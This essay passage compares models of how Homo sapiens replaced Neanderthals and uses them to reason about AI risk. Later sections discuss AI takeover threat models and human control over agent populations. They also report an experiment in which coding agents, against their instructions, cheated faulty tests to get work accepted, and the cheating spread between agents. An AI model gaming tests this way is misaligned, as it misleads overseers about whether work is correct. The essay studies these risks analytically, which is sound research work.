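The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow modelled the replacement in 1989 and found that a small difference in mortality could have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. Among recent hunter-gatherers, roughly half of all children survive to the age of 15. If both populations had the same birth rate, but 50 in every 100 modern human children grew up and only 49 in every 100 Neanderthal children did, modern humans would have an advantage of about 2 percent per generation. That would be enough to take them from a tenth of the combined population to nine tenths in about 5,400 years. Nobody could detect a difference of one child in a hundred from the surviving skeletons.

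Such a difference could have come from better planning, but also from warmer clothes, fewer harmful mutations or milder diseases. Zubrow's result makes a small advantage a plausible cause, but we can't tell from it what the advantage was.

In 2016, William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki proposed that Homo sapiens had a cultural advantage. In their model, a larger population can sustain more culture, and more culture allows the same land to support more people. This feedback lets a small group of newcomers displace a larger resident population if the newcomers arrive with a big enough cultural lead, even when the two populations are equally intelligent.

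Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, looked for signs of competition in the archaeological record. They relied on the ecological principle, summarized in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, that two species with exactly the same needs can't live side by side indefinitely. Species whose needs differ somewhat can coexist, depending on how much food there is.

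Banks and colleagues used a computer program to combine dated archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate and identify the temperatures, rainfall and terrain, in combination, that each population had lived in. The program then mapped everywhere else with suitable conditions. They did this for three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. The second was a severe cold spell and the third was mild.

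Banks and colleagues concluded that modern humans had kept Neanderthals out of places where they could otherwise have lived. When the researchers applied the Neanderthals' cold-period preferences to the mild period, the suitable area grew, though it should have shrunk if climate had driven the Neanderthals out. Yet the Neanderthal sites from the mild period were all near the Mediterranean, while modern humans had spread into a wider range of environments than before.

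This test is clever but uses very little data. There were nine Neanderthal sites for the cold spell and only five for the mild period that followed. The projected map covered three or four of those five, depending on how strictly it was drawn. A random map of the same size would have done as well between 6 and 14 percent of the time.

The dates are a more serious problem. Shultz and colleagues mention newer work suggesting that modern carbon had contaminated samples from the supposedly youngest Neanderthal sites in Spain and Portugal, and that the sites really date to around 41,000 to 42,000 years ago. If so, there may have been no Neanderthals left in the mild period, and the five sites can't show where modern humans had confined them. Even if Banks and colleagues are right about competition, they don't identify what made modern humans better at it.

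### Replacement by migration and chance

Kolodny and Feldman tried to explain the replacement without assuming that Homo sapiens had any advantage. In their model, modern human bands initially fill Africa and Neanderthal bands fill Europe, which includes the Levant. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band from the same region replaces it, regardless of which population either belongs to. Occasionally, a band from Africa migrates to Europe, where it may fill a vacancy. The simulation runs until one population is gone.

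If migration goes only from Africa to Europe, modern humans are certain to replace Neanderthals eventually. If modern humans die out in Europe, more arrive from Africa, but no new Neanderthals arrive if the Neanderthals die out. It is like a fair coin-tossing game between a player with a fixed stake and an opponent who can always borrow more money. This holds no matter how rare migrants are, and even if the African population is no larger than the European one.

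Kolodny and Feldman also model migration in both directions between Africa and Europe. If each band is equally likely to migrate, the odds favour the larger population by roughly the square of the size ratio, so a population twice as large is about four times as likely to replace the other as to be replaced. With ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, Neanderthals in the model had about a 10 percent chance of replacing Homo sapiens even when equal numbers of migrants went each way. For an even chance, European bands had to migrate at 100 times the African rate.

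A model that always ends in replacement is useful only if replacement takes about as long in the model as it did in reality. Kolodny and Feldman tested theirs against a 12,000-year overlap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens. Assuming that Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, they found that the archaeological record would contradict the model only if each territory passed from one band to another less than once in about 500 years, or fewer than about 24 times during the overlap.

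Replacement without an advantage is harder to explain under the shorter estimates of the overlap. To fit 24 changes into 5,400 years, a territory has to change hands every 225 years, or 11 percent of territories per generation. To fit them into 2,600 years, it has to change hands every 108 years, or 23 percent per generation. Rates among recent traditional societies range from 2 to 30 percent, so even the faster turnover isn't absurd. But those rates come from settled groups of hundreds or thousands of people who live largely by farming, and nobody knows whether they apply to bands of Ice Age hunters.

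### Why two simulations of drift disagree

Shultz and colleagues built a similar model and concluded that drift was much too slow. Their model starts with 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern human bands in a single row. When a band at the border dies out, the neighbours on either side compete for its place. The modern humans' chance of winning is a parameter of the model, and a value of 0.5 gives neither side an advantage.

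With an even chance in each border contest, modern humans took over the whole row about half the time. By the standard formula for a random walk, a 51 percent chance of winning each contest raises their chance of taking the whole row to 88 percent, and a 52 percent chance raises it to 98 percent. This supports Ogihara's general point that small differences can have large effects when a contest repeats many times.

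Drift was also slow. In the neutral simulations, each place in the row changed hands about 2,500 times before one side won. To fit that into 10,000 years, the average band would have to die out after four years, too soon to raise one generation of children. If bands lasted 20 years, drift would need 50,000 years. Giving one side a 55 percent chance of winning each contest cut the number of changes to about 500, which would fit into 10,000 years even if bands lasted 20 years.

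Kolodny and Feldman also made a version of their model with a map, and got far lower numbers. A typical territory changed hands just 28 times with 100 bands and 694 times with 500. The disagreement seems to come mostly from the shape of the map. Their 100 bands formed a chain only ten steps long, and their 500 bands a chain of 50 steps. A border that moves at random takes about four times as long to go twice as far, so a chain five times as long should need about 25 times as many changes, which matches their results. Doubling the length to the 100 steps in Shultz and colleagues' row should bring the number of changes to about 2,800, close to the 2,500 that Shultz and colleagues found.

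The two teams agree about how drift works but differ on how many steps it takes to cross the map. If a band typically lasted 25 years, drift could have replaced the Neanderthals within 5,400 years only if the chain was no more than about 28 steps long. If a band typically lasted a century, the limit is about 14 steps. Europe was not really a chain, and bands could travel long distances or go around each other, so it is hard to say which model is closer to the truth.

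A shorter overlap also suggests that a single row of 100 bands is too slow. If Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped for 5,400 years instead of 10,000, even the simulation with a 55 percent advantage would leave bands only 11 years each. Shultz and colleagues' estimate of 50,000 years for drift therefore depends heavily on the layout they chose.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Kolodny and Feldman's result depends on migrants coming mainly from Africa, or on Africa having a much larger population. Shultz and colleagues suspect that either condition would itself reflect an advantage. If modern humans could settle in Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals couldn't settle in theirs, that looks like a difference in ability to survive. A population may also grow much larger than its neighbour because it is better at surviving and reproducing.

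Homo sapiens did not necessarily need to be more capable than Neanderthals to replace them. Africa is bigger than Ice Age Europe and had no ice sheets, so it could have supported more people even if the two groups had been identical. In that case, modern humans would have won because of where they lived. Shultz and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but don't think the evidence shows it happened.

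### Extinction without any competition

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, left modern humans out of their simulations altogether. They used software that conservation biologists use to estimate whether an endangered species will survive, with birth and death rates from recent hunter-gatherers. Their simulated Neanderthals therefore differed from modern humans only in their small numbers. The populations began with 50 to 5,000 people, and each simulation ran for 10,000 years.

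At the levels of genetic damage estimated for living people, inbreeding threatened only the populations that began with 50 members. The 2026 study *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* found no significant increase in harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals. However, two of its three measures came fairly close to significance, and the lack of a late increase is compatible with Harris and Nielsen's claim that Neanderthals had carried a heavy load of such mutations all along.

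Allee effects did much more damage. These are the difficulties of living in a thinly spread population, such as finding a mate or enough people for a hunt. Vaesen and colleagues represented them with a simple formula for the share of women who give birth in a given year:

share = 0.33 × N / (N + A)

Here N is the population size and A is the strength of the Allee effect. Without it, a third of women give birth each year, so births are three years apart. In a population of 1,000, setting A to 301 lowers the share to about a quarter and lengthens the gap to four years. This wiped out the population in all ten simulations. With a gap of 3.6 years, the population died out in at least one in ten simulations.

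The average gap between births in recent hunter-gatherer groups ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a four-year gap is ordinary. This makes the danger of dying out look real. But some actual groups have had gaps of four or five years and survived, presumably because fewer of their children died. The simulations kept death rates fixed, so they may exaggerate how fragile a small population is.

The timing of the extinction is a bigger difficulty. Genetic evidence suggests that the Neanderthal population had been small for most of its history, yet it lasted some 350,000 years and then disappeared within a few thousand years of the main arrival of modern humans. If the risk of dying out by chance had been 10 percent in every 5,000 years, the Neanderthals would have had about one chance in 1,600 of surviving all 70 such periods. A risk of about 1 percent per period would have given them an even chance.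 At that level of risk, extinction would have been very unlikely to fall by coincidence in the period when modern humans arrived.

Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive for a very long time before chance events wipe it out. They also suggest that modern humans may have hastened the extinction simply by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them. The second suggestion explains the timing much better than bad luck does. It makes modern humans part of the cause, but doesn't require them to have been more intelligent.

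### Dilution by interbreeding

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, modelled the absorption hypothesis that Schoenemann and colleagues favour. They assume many Neanderthal tribes of constant size and a modern human population large enough never to run out of migrants. In each wave of migration, a few newcomers replace an equal number of residents and interbreed with the rest.

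If newcomers replace a fraction x of the breeding adults in each wave, the Neanderthal share of the tribe's genes after j waves is (1 − x)^j. If x is one fifteenth, half of the Neanderthal share is gone after ten waves. After 77 waves, 99 percent of people carry two modern human copies of any given gene. Those 77 waves take about 3,800 years if one arrives every 50 years, and about 11,500 if one arrives every 150.

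Amadei and colleagues give a range of 10,000 to 30,000 years, with newcomers replacing between 0.8 and 8 percent of breeding adults per wave. Schoenemann and colleagues argue that a few thousand years is too short for a small mental advantage to have mattered much, but the explanation they prefer usually needs longer than that too. Faster immigration shortens the time enough, as in the 3,800-year example, but only if newcomers reach nearly every tribe at that rate.

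DNA from the last Neanderthals is harder to reconcile with the model. If dilution was steady, late Neanderthals should have been heavily mixed. But a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia, who lived about 40,000 years ago, had only about 2 percent modern human ancestry. Even with the slowest immigration that Amadei and colleagues consider, a tribe would pass 2 percent after three of more than 600 waves. A Neanderthal from the Altai mountains in Siberia, who lived about 80,000 years earlier than the Vindija one, had more modern human ancestry.

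Amadei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that gene flow was uneven and that the surviving late genomes come from unusually isolated groups. They could be right, since only a handful of late genomes exist. But if isolated groups like the one at Vindija were common, genetic dilution doesn't explain why those groups disappeared.

### Could the record settle it?

All these models end with the Neanderthals gone, so we can't use that outcome to choose between them. Suppose a restaurant closes after its rent doubles and a rival opens across the street. One accountant might show that the rent alone would have bankrupted it, and another that the rival alone would have. Both can be right, and to find out what happened we'd need to know when the money ran out and where the customers went.

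Feldman co-wrote both the 2016 model, in which culture gives modern humans an advantage, and the 2017 model, in which they have none. The two are compatible because each shows only that its proposed cause would have been enough for replacement. Kolodny and Feldman present the 2017 model as a null hypothesis, a default explanation to keep until the evidence rules it out, and think it should be preferred because it is simpler. They consider it highly likely that some differences between the two populations affected survival, but argue that replacement didn't require any such difference.

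Simplicity is a weak reason to prefer the drift model. The model doesn't assume that Homo sapiens had an advantage, but it requires a one-way flow of migrants or a much larger African population, and those need explaining too. Failing to rule out drift as the default explanation also doesn't confirm it, especially when nobody knows how often bands died out or how many people Europe could feed.

Evidence about how the replacement happened would help distinguish drift from a strong advantage. Under drift, modern humans should sometimes have become fairly common in a region and then declined. If they had a strong advantage, this should almost never have happened once they had established themselves. Kolodny and Feldman point to signs of such episodes, including modern human remains in the Levant from about 120,000 years ago and traces of interbreeding from roughly 100,000 years ago. The much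 older Apidima fossils from Greece also fit this pattern.

These false starts are good evidence that modern humans did not always have a strong advantage. They are weaker evidence about the final replacement, because modern humans could have gained an advantage in the meantime, a possibility Shultz and colleagues raise. If they did, a change in culture is a more obvious explanation than a change in the brain, though the record doesn't exclude either.

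Shultz and colleagues argue that if the border between the two populations had moved at random, Neanderthals should have pushed into Africa several times before they disappeared. Archaeologists have found no Neanderthal fossils or tools there. Shultz and colleagues also say that people south of the Sahara have no Neanderthal DNA, but more recent estimates put the share in African genomes at close to 0.5 percent. Modern humans returning from Eurasia could have brought this DNA with them, so it doesn't show that Neanderthals ever lived in Africa.

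This is evidence against a border that moved freely in both directions. It is much weaker evidence against Kolodny and Feldman's main model, which includes no Neanderthal migration into Africa. Shultz and colleagues answer that modern humans travelled from Europe to East Africa around 30,000 years ago, so the route was open. But an open route doesn't mean that equally many people used it in both directions.

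Modern humans replaced three other populations: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and archaic people in Africa. If they had an even chance each time, the probability of replacing all three was one in eight. Under drift, though, a population's chance of replacing another equals its initial share of their combined number. If modern humans outnumbered each rival by ten to one, they had a 91 percent chance each time and a 75 percent chance of replacing all three. The three replacements are therefore poor evidence against drift unless the populations started out about equal in size.

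A slight advantage also matters less in small populations, because drift outweighs selection when the population size multiplied by the advantage, s, is about 1 or less. Kolodny and Feldman calculate that an advantage of 0.01 percent would have made little difference across the whole population, and that the same might be true of an advantage of 0.1 or even 1 percent where only hundreds or thousands of people were in contact. In such places, chance could have outweighed a slight cognitive advantage, and a slight advantage on the Neanderthals' side would probably not have saved them.

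The evidence makes it fairly likely that modern humans had some advantage by the end, even if only in numbers. The Neanderthals' long survival before modern humans arrived counts against pure bad luck, and the late genomes count against steady dilution as the full explanation. But none of this shows that the advantage was mental. Shultz and colleagues, who argue for an advantage, stress that Neanderthals could have been as intelligent as modern humans, or more so, and still have lost. They count even a change in climate that hurt only Neanderthals as a fitness advantage for modern humans.

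Kolodny and Feldman give a reason to doubt that any advantage was mental. Archaeologists have found no clear trail of advanced tools along modern humans' route into Europe, though we might expect one if superior minds and culture had made the expansion possible. In the Levant, the two populations' tools were indistinguishable just before the replacement. Elaborate tools and art became common in Europe only around the time the populations met, and reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia 10,000 to 20,000 years later. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the expansion may have caused this cultural change, as people met new neighbours and had to cope with new surroundings. This weakens the case for a visible cultural lead, but there could still have been a slight difference in planning or cooperation that didn't affect tools.

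### What the experts thought

Most palaeoanthropologists seem to favour demographic explanations. Population size had the highest rating in the survey by Vaesen and colleagues, which recorded opinion as of 2020. Demographic factors averaged 3.41 out of 6, environmental factors 3.08 and competitive advantages 2.40. Cognitive advantage ranked second to last of the eleven named factors, above only physical advantages such as body shape.

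Ratings of cognitive advantage ranged from 0 to 6, with a standard deviation of 1.81, compared with 1.36 for population size. Thirty-nine respondents had endorsed a cognitive advantage in their own recent work, and 109 had endorsed population size. Vaesen and colleagues found no meaningful connection between respondents' answers and their political and social attitudes.

The survey has some limits. About 29 percent of the researchers invited by email responded, and other participants came through Twitter. Vaesen was also the lead author of the 2019 extinction model, although that doesn't make the ratings wrong. The list of causes omitted absorption through interbreeding, the explanation that Schoenemann and colleagues now prefer. Two respondents wrote it in, but we can't tell how many others would have chosen it if it had been listed.

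Respondents could also give high ratings to several causes, and those who favoured demography were no less likely to favour competition. Someone might reasonably rate population size a 5 and cognitive advantage a 3 if they thought that small numbers made Neanderthals vulnerable and that modern humans' slight cognitive advantage contributed to their extinction. Naming population size as the main cause also doesn't explain why there were so few Neanderthals and so many modern humans.

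## Individual intelligence compared with numbers and shared knowledge

If modern humans replaced the Neanderthals through larger numbers, wider social networks or better ways of passing on knowledge, AI might still be dangerous for the same reasons. People can run as many copies of an AI system as they have computers for, and each copy starts with all the skills of the original.

### How small and isolated Neanderthal groups were

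According to an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, only around 10,000 Neanderthals were alive at any one time. The most direct evidence of their group size comes from the DNA of eleven Neanderthals from a cave in the Altai mountains of Siberia. As Longrich explains in *Networks and Neanderthals*, several of them were close relatives, including a father and daughter, so they probably belonged to a single band. They often inherited the same version of a gene from both parents, which is typical of small populations because these lose gene variants more easily. If one person in ten carries a gene for curly hair, a single death can remove it from a band of ten, but a band of fifty has five carriers. Models based on the Altai DNA suggest bands of about 20 people.

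Small groups can lose skills in the same way. Suppose one person in ten knows how to make good fish traps, and each of these experts has a 20 percent chance of dying in a hard winter before teaching anyone. A band of ten has a 20 percent chance of losing the skill. A band of fifty loses it only if all five experts die, a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. The real difference would be smaller, because a winter that kills one expert is likely to kill others, but the larger band is still much less likely to lose the skill.

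Longrich also counts the possible links between people in a band. A band of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links, so a band of 20 has 190 and a band of 60 has 1,770. This number grows roughly with the square of the band's size, not exponentially as Longrich says. The ninefold increase also probably overstates the larger band's advantage, because each person in it has only about three times as many companions. And 60 is the top of the range for recent hunter-gatherers, whose bands can have as few as ten people, so a Neanderthal band of 20 would fall within that range.

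Any advantage modern humans had here was more likely in the links between bands. Recent hunter-gatherer bands belong to loose tribes of a thousand people or more, connected by marriage, language and friendship. A band that forgets how to make fish traps can relearn the skill from its neighbours if it has friendly contact with them.

Some Neanderthals seem to have had little to do with their neighbours. Thorin, a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin in southern France, lived about 45,000 years ago. Khan (2024), in *All together now*, reports that Thorin's lineage had separated from other European Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago. For more than 50,000 years, it did not interbreed even with people who lived a week's walk away. Pearce, an Oxford researcher, argues from archaeological evidence that modern humans kept up social ties with more people, over greater distances, than Neanderthals of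 the same period.

The genetic evidence has serious limits, though. The Altai band is a single group from the far eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range. Thorin had genetic links to Neanderthals in Spain and Portugal, so his people were not completely isolated. Earlier finds had suggested that Neanderthals were genetically very similar from the Atlantic to Siberia. Khan thinks the best explanation is that their population repeatedly crashed and regrew from a single surviving group. If so, their low diversity partly reflects old disasters, and we can't use it to work out exactly how large an ordinary group was. Genes are also an imperfect guide to the spread of ideas, because people can copy a neighbouring group's spears without interbreeding.

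Modern humans lived at Grotte Mandrin about 54,000 years ago, and Neanderthals later reoccupied it. This also complicates the claim that modern humans' networks gave them a reliable advantage, and it conflicts with Longrich's statement that Neanderthals, as far as we know, never successfully took back territory they had lost.

It's also hard to separate the effect of wide networks from the minds of the people in them. Pearce argues that differences in social life affected how the brain developed, and so how complex a society each population could manage. Khan suggests that Neanderthals were individually more inventive, while modern humans had a stronger urge to socialize and imitate. Khan draws on the archaeologist Ludovic Slimak, who sees individual creative choices in Neanderthal tools and efficient uniformity in those of modern humans. Neanderthals must have copied one another too, or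 their toolmaking traditions would not have lasted so long. Still, if Khan is right, the first reading is correct that a mental difference helped modern humans win, though the difference was in sociability rather than intelligence.

### Henrich's account of cumulative culture

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests why numbers and networks could matter so much. He argues that without the knowledge they get from their culture, individual humans are not much more intelligent than other apes, and that human power comes from a feedback loop. When a group has useful knowledge, such as how to cook or make tools, people who learn well have more surviving children. Natural selection then favours bigger brains and better social learning, which let the group build up more knowledge.

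The loop is hard to start. A big brain uses a lot of energy and is worth having mainly if there is plenty to learn from others, but a group can't build up much knowledge without big brains. Henrich suggests that our ancestors got the loop started after they came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands, made it easier to find tools that others had left behind, and forced them into larger groups for protection against predators. Lasting bonds between mates gave children more relatives to learn from and more people to feed them while they grew up slowly. Henrich considers this part of the story quite speculative.

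Neanderthals and modern humans shared most of this history, so the feedback between culture and brains had already begun in both when they met. It could have run faster in a population with more people and better connections. Henrich argues that causation runs both ways, so a mental advantage can result from a cultural one, whereas defenders of the first reading suggest that culture simply comes from better brains.

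According to Khan, the geneticist David Reich thinks a cultural innovation may have caused the expansion of modern humans around 50,000 years ago, without any new mutation. Genetic changes often come after cultural ones. For example, people kept dairy animals for thousands of years before the ability to digest milk as adults became common. Reich presents his explanation as a hypothesis, and nobody has identified the innovation.

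### Whether the gain from culture can happen only once

Some people conclude from this kind of account that AI can't repeat what humans did. Vinding points out that humans, who once had no physics, can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A greater intelligence could improve these predictions slightly, but it could not repeat that first advance. Humans also once used only the energy in their food and now harvest vast amounts from their surroundings. AI could increase the amount, but people already do that every year. Vinding therefore thinks it unlikely that a single AI will suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world, but stresses that this is no reason for complacency about AI risk.

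Barnett made the same argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI will advance. Barnett mostly agrees with Henrich, though he thinks individual humans are smarter than individual chimpanzees. He calls the accumulation of culture "a zero-to-one discontinuity" because humans were the first to do it at all, which led them to build a civilization separate from other animals. He argues that an AI that accumulates knowledge slightly faster than people would have no reason to start its own civilization and would join the human economy, like a brilliant professor or an easily copied worker.

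Another commenter replied that the limits on how fast humans accumulate knowledge are mostly biological. People sleep, become less flexible with age, die, and can't run several copies of themselves, and AI need not have these limits. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued that humans depend on learning from others because their brains are small and their lives are short. Shah still expects AI systems to learn from others, because doing so lets them use what humanity already knows.

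Neanderthals are a problem for the one-time argument. Their tools and long-lived traditions show that they had already made the jump from no culture to some. If modern humans replaced them by accumulating knowledge better, then an improvement *after* the jump was enough for one population to displace another. Anyone who uses the second reading to reassure people about AI should therefore be careful about combining it with Vinding's argument. The more they attribute the replacement to better shared knowledge, the harder it is to argue that only the first step matters.

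Vinding and Barnett could answer that displacing a neighbour is a much smaller achievement than going from stone tools to spacecraft. Modern humans did not suddenly become a technological civilization when they reached Europe. That is a fair answer to the worry that an AI will invent a whole new technology in a few days, but not to the worry that people will slowly lose land, wealth and influence to a population that learns faster.

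### Yudkowsky on one-time gains

Yudkowsky had already argued both sides of this question in his 2013 paper. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, but there are also far more humans, and they communicate far better. The more of the difference we attribute to numbers and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. In that case, larger or better-designed minds might give AI a much smaller advantage than human achievements like the moon landing would suggest.

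He first considers the objection that culture needs intelligence. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra after a million years. He replies that speech and writing could still be a threshold that humans have already crossed, and that nobody can gain by crossing it again.

But humans may be only just over the threshold. They can't transfer a complete skill from one mind to another or duplicate their best thinkers. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who share their thoughts directly, as AIs might. People may have only 1 percent of such a group's ability to pool knowledge.

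Another reply is that the first 1 percent of the ability to share knowledge could be worth more than the other 99. In Yudkowsky's example, a thousand beings with 1 percent of this ability outcompete 100 million with none, but a thousand with perfect sharing can't outcompete 100 million with 1 percent. If a civilization's power is simply its population multiplied by the output of each member, the first 1 percent must make each member more than 100,000 times as productive, and the other 99 percent must multiply that productivity by less than 100,000.

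This example is reassuring mainly because it assumes very few AIs. People outnumber its thousand AIs 100,000 to one, so the AIs would lose even if perfect sharing made each of them 50,000 times as productive. With a million AIs, any gain of more than a hundredfold would be enough for them to win.

Yudkowsky's last counterargument is about the printing press. If the big gains had come from being able to share knowledge at all, printing should have added little, because people had already been speaking and writing for thousands of years. Yet he thinks the press and the industrial revolution that followed brought larger gains than speech or writing had. This is suggestive, but the industrial revolution came about three centuries after the press and had many other causes.

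A calculation also suggests that better copying can keep bringing gains. In an example from *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, people copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time. Raising this to 95 percent doubles the average number of people the skill passes through before someone gets it wrong, from 10 to 20. The average is 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct copy, so it reaches 100 people at 99 percent and 1,000 at 99.9 percent. The gains grow as copying approaches perfection, whereas the one-time argument depends on them shrinking. However, people can already copy books and computer files almost perfectly, so AI's advantage would be in copying skills that nobody has written down.

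A 1999 chess game illustrates how much people lose because they can't copy skills from one another. More than 50,000 people played against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, voting on each move over the internet. They played far better than their strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky thinks they would have done better if they could have copied chess skill between players. He later added that Kasparov had been reading their online discussions, which makes the result much weaker evidence.

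Yudkowsky also considers a possible threshold of general intelligence, beyond which a mind can understand anything understandable. He finds this less convincing than the argument from communication, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He concludes that our ancestors probably crossed important thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones are in the past. He admits that historical growth rates can hardly prove or disprove such claims.

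### Grace on where human power comes from

Grace argues that human success does not come from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered and from the systems that let strangers work together, such as banks and the internet. Intelligence produced much of this, but Bob contributed very little of that intelligence.

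She concludes that an AI slightly more intelligent than a person should not be able to do what a whole society can. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the time. Anyone who expects one AI somewhat smarter than a person to develop better weapons by itself may be off by a factor of about 100,000.

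This is a good argument against the fear that a single, slightly superhuman AI will quickly take over. As Grace recognizes, it is much weaker against the fear that 100,000 such AIs working together will do so. She thinks AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If human power comes mainly from those abilities, AI may be in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence would suggest.

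There is now some evidence for the first part of Grace's guess. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had essentially mastered the test. This shows that they can use knowledge people have written down. Grace points out that people also learn by copying habits and by using things like factories, which contain knowledge that may not be on the internet. She expects AI systems to gain access to this knowledge too, if people give them the same opportunities.

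Grace doubts that AI would gain power this way mainly because she expects AI systems to contribute to a shared stock of technology rather than build their own. Most human households do the same, selling their work and buying what others have made. She expects the AI systems' owners to collect the money. An AI twice as intelligent as any person wouldn't get technology twice as good, and without wages it might not even get a larger share of what exists.

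### AI systems as a population

Companies already run large numbers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. That is roughly three times the estimated number of Neanderthals alive at any one time. The comparison indicates scale only roughly, because an agent is not equivalent to a person and a company can start or stop thousands of agents in a day.

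These agents do a large share of the company's work. According to Anthropic's amended securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. The share of research and development that Claude leads may be a better one. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Huamani reports that the share Claude leads rose from nothing in February to 26 percent in August.

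Having many agents matters less if they can't learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents solving programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code that passed the test. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. The cheaters all wrote their own code, so they had picked up the idea rather than copied the text.

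Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six others. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat every time. In networks where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Only 768 of the 32,640 possible pairs of agents in each network were connected. A behaviour can therefore spread widely through a population in which each member sees few others.

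However, most of the agents who cheated early on probably thought of it independently of the one planted cheater. Early on, 11 percent cheated, but only six agents in each network, or about 3 percent of those free to choose, could see the planted cheater's work directly. In a separate experiment, agents were more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail, even when nobody had shown them how.

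This kind of learning also falls well short of cumulative culture. Henrich's feedback loop requires each generation to keep what the last one learned and add to it, and these agents mostly didn't keep it. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. In another experiment, a new agent took over with only the written notes of an agent that had seen a cheat get accepted. It cheated 39 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheating.

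One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings could spread too. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. So whether agents become more dangerous by learning from one another depends on the models and on what they see the others do.

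AI companies can also pass on what agents learn by using it to train the next model. Every copy of that model then starts with the new skill, much like Yudkowsky's duplicated Einsteins. No human population has been able to do this. For now, though, people at the company decide what goes into the training and when it happens.

If Homo sapiens prevailed over the Neanderthals through numbers and shared knowledge, AI systems could be dangerous even without a large lead in individual intelligence. The danger would depend mostly on how much control people keep over the number of these systems and what they can do.

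### What people still have to grant

People decide how many AI agents run, because the agents need computers and electricity that people own, whereas Neanderthals could not control how many rivals they faced. People also decide which accounts, machines and money the agents can use. Grace adds that people control agents' access to employment and legal rights, without which even a very fast learner benefits much less from society's shared knowledge.

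People also choose most of the goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude for programming. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and left most decisions about how to do it to Claude. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so human knowledge still made the AI more useful.

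Human supervision also limits the speed of the process. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, if people must do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the whole job can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. This limit gives people some control, but it also gives companies a strong reason to let AI do the reviewing.

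It would also become harder to take these permissions back. According to The Decoder, one scenario Anthropic has described is a company of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If such a company switched off its agents, it would lose almost all its capacity, and a competitor that kept theirs running would take its customers. Each company could still decide how many agents to run, but few could run far fewer and stay competitive unless their competitors did the same.

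## Whether a result at a small gap can be extended to a large one

If a slight cognitive advantage did let Homo sapiens displace the Neanderthals, then a gap of perhaps 0.14 SD was enough. To draw a conclusion about AI, we would also need to know how the outcome changes as the gap grows, and we can infer little about that from a single result at a tiny gap.

### Three ways the outcome could depend on the gap

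Suppose the 0.14 SD gap gave modern humans a selective advantage of 2 percent per generation. The 2 percent figure is invented, but it shows how widely the possibilities differ.

If the advantage is proportional to the gap, a population one SD ahead of its rival would have an advantage of about 14 percent. A population ten SD ahead would have an advantage of 143 percent, so its lead in numbers would more than double every generation.

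The advantage might instead come from crossing a threshold, such as the ability to explain a plan in full sentences. If modern humans were just above the threshold and Neanderthals just below it, a tiny difference would have produced the whole 2 percent advantage. A lead of ten standard deviations might produce no larger advantage unless it crossed another threshold.

Or the benefit might level off. Hunters who can predict where a herd will cross a river gain a lot over hunters who can't, but predicting the crossing to the minute adds little. In that case the advantage might reach 3 percent at one SD and never go higher.

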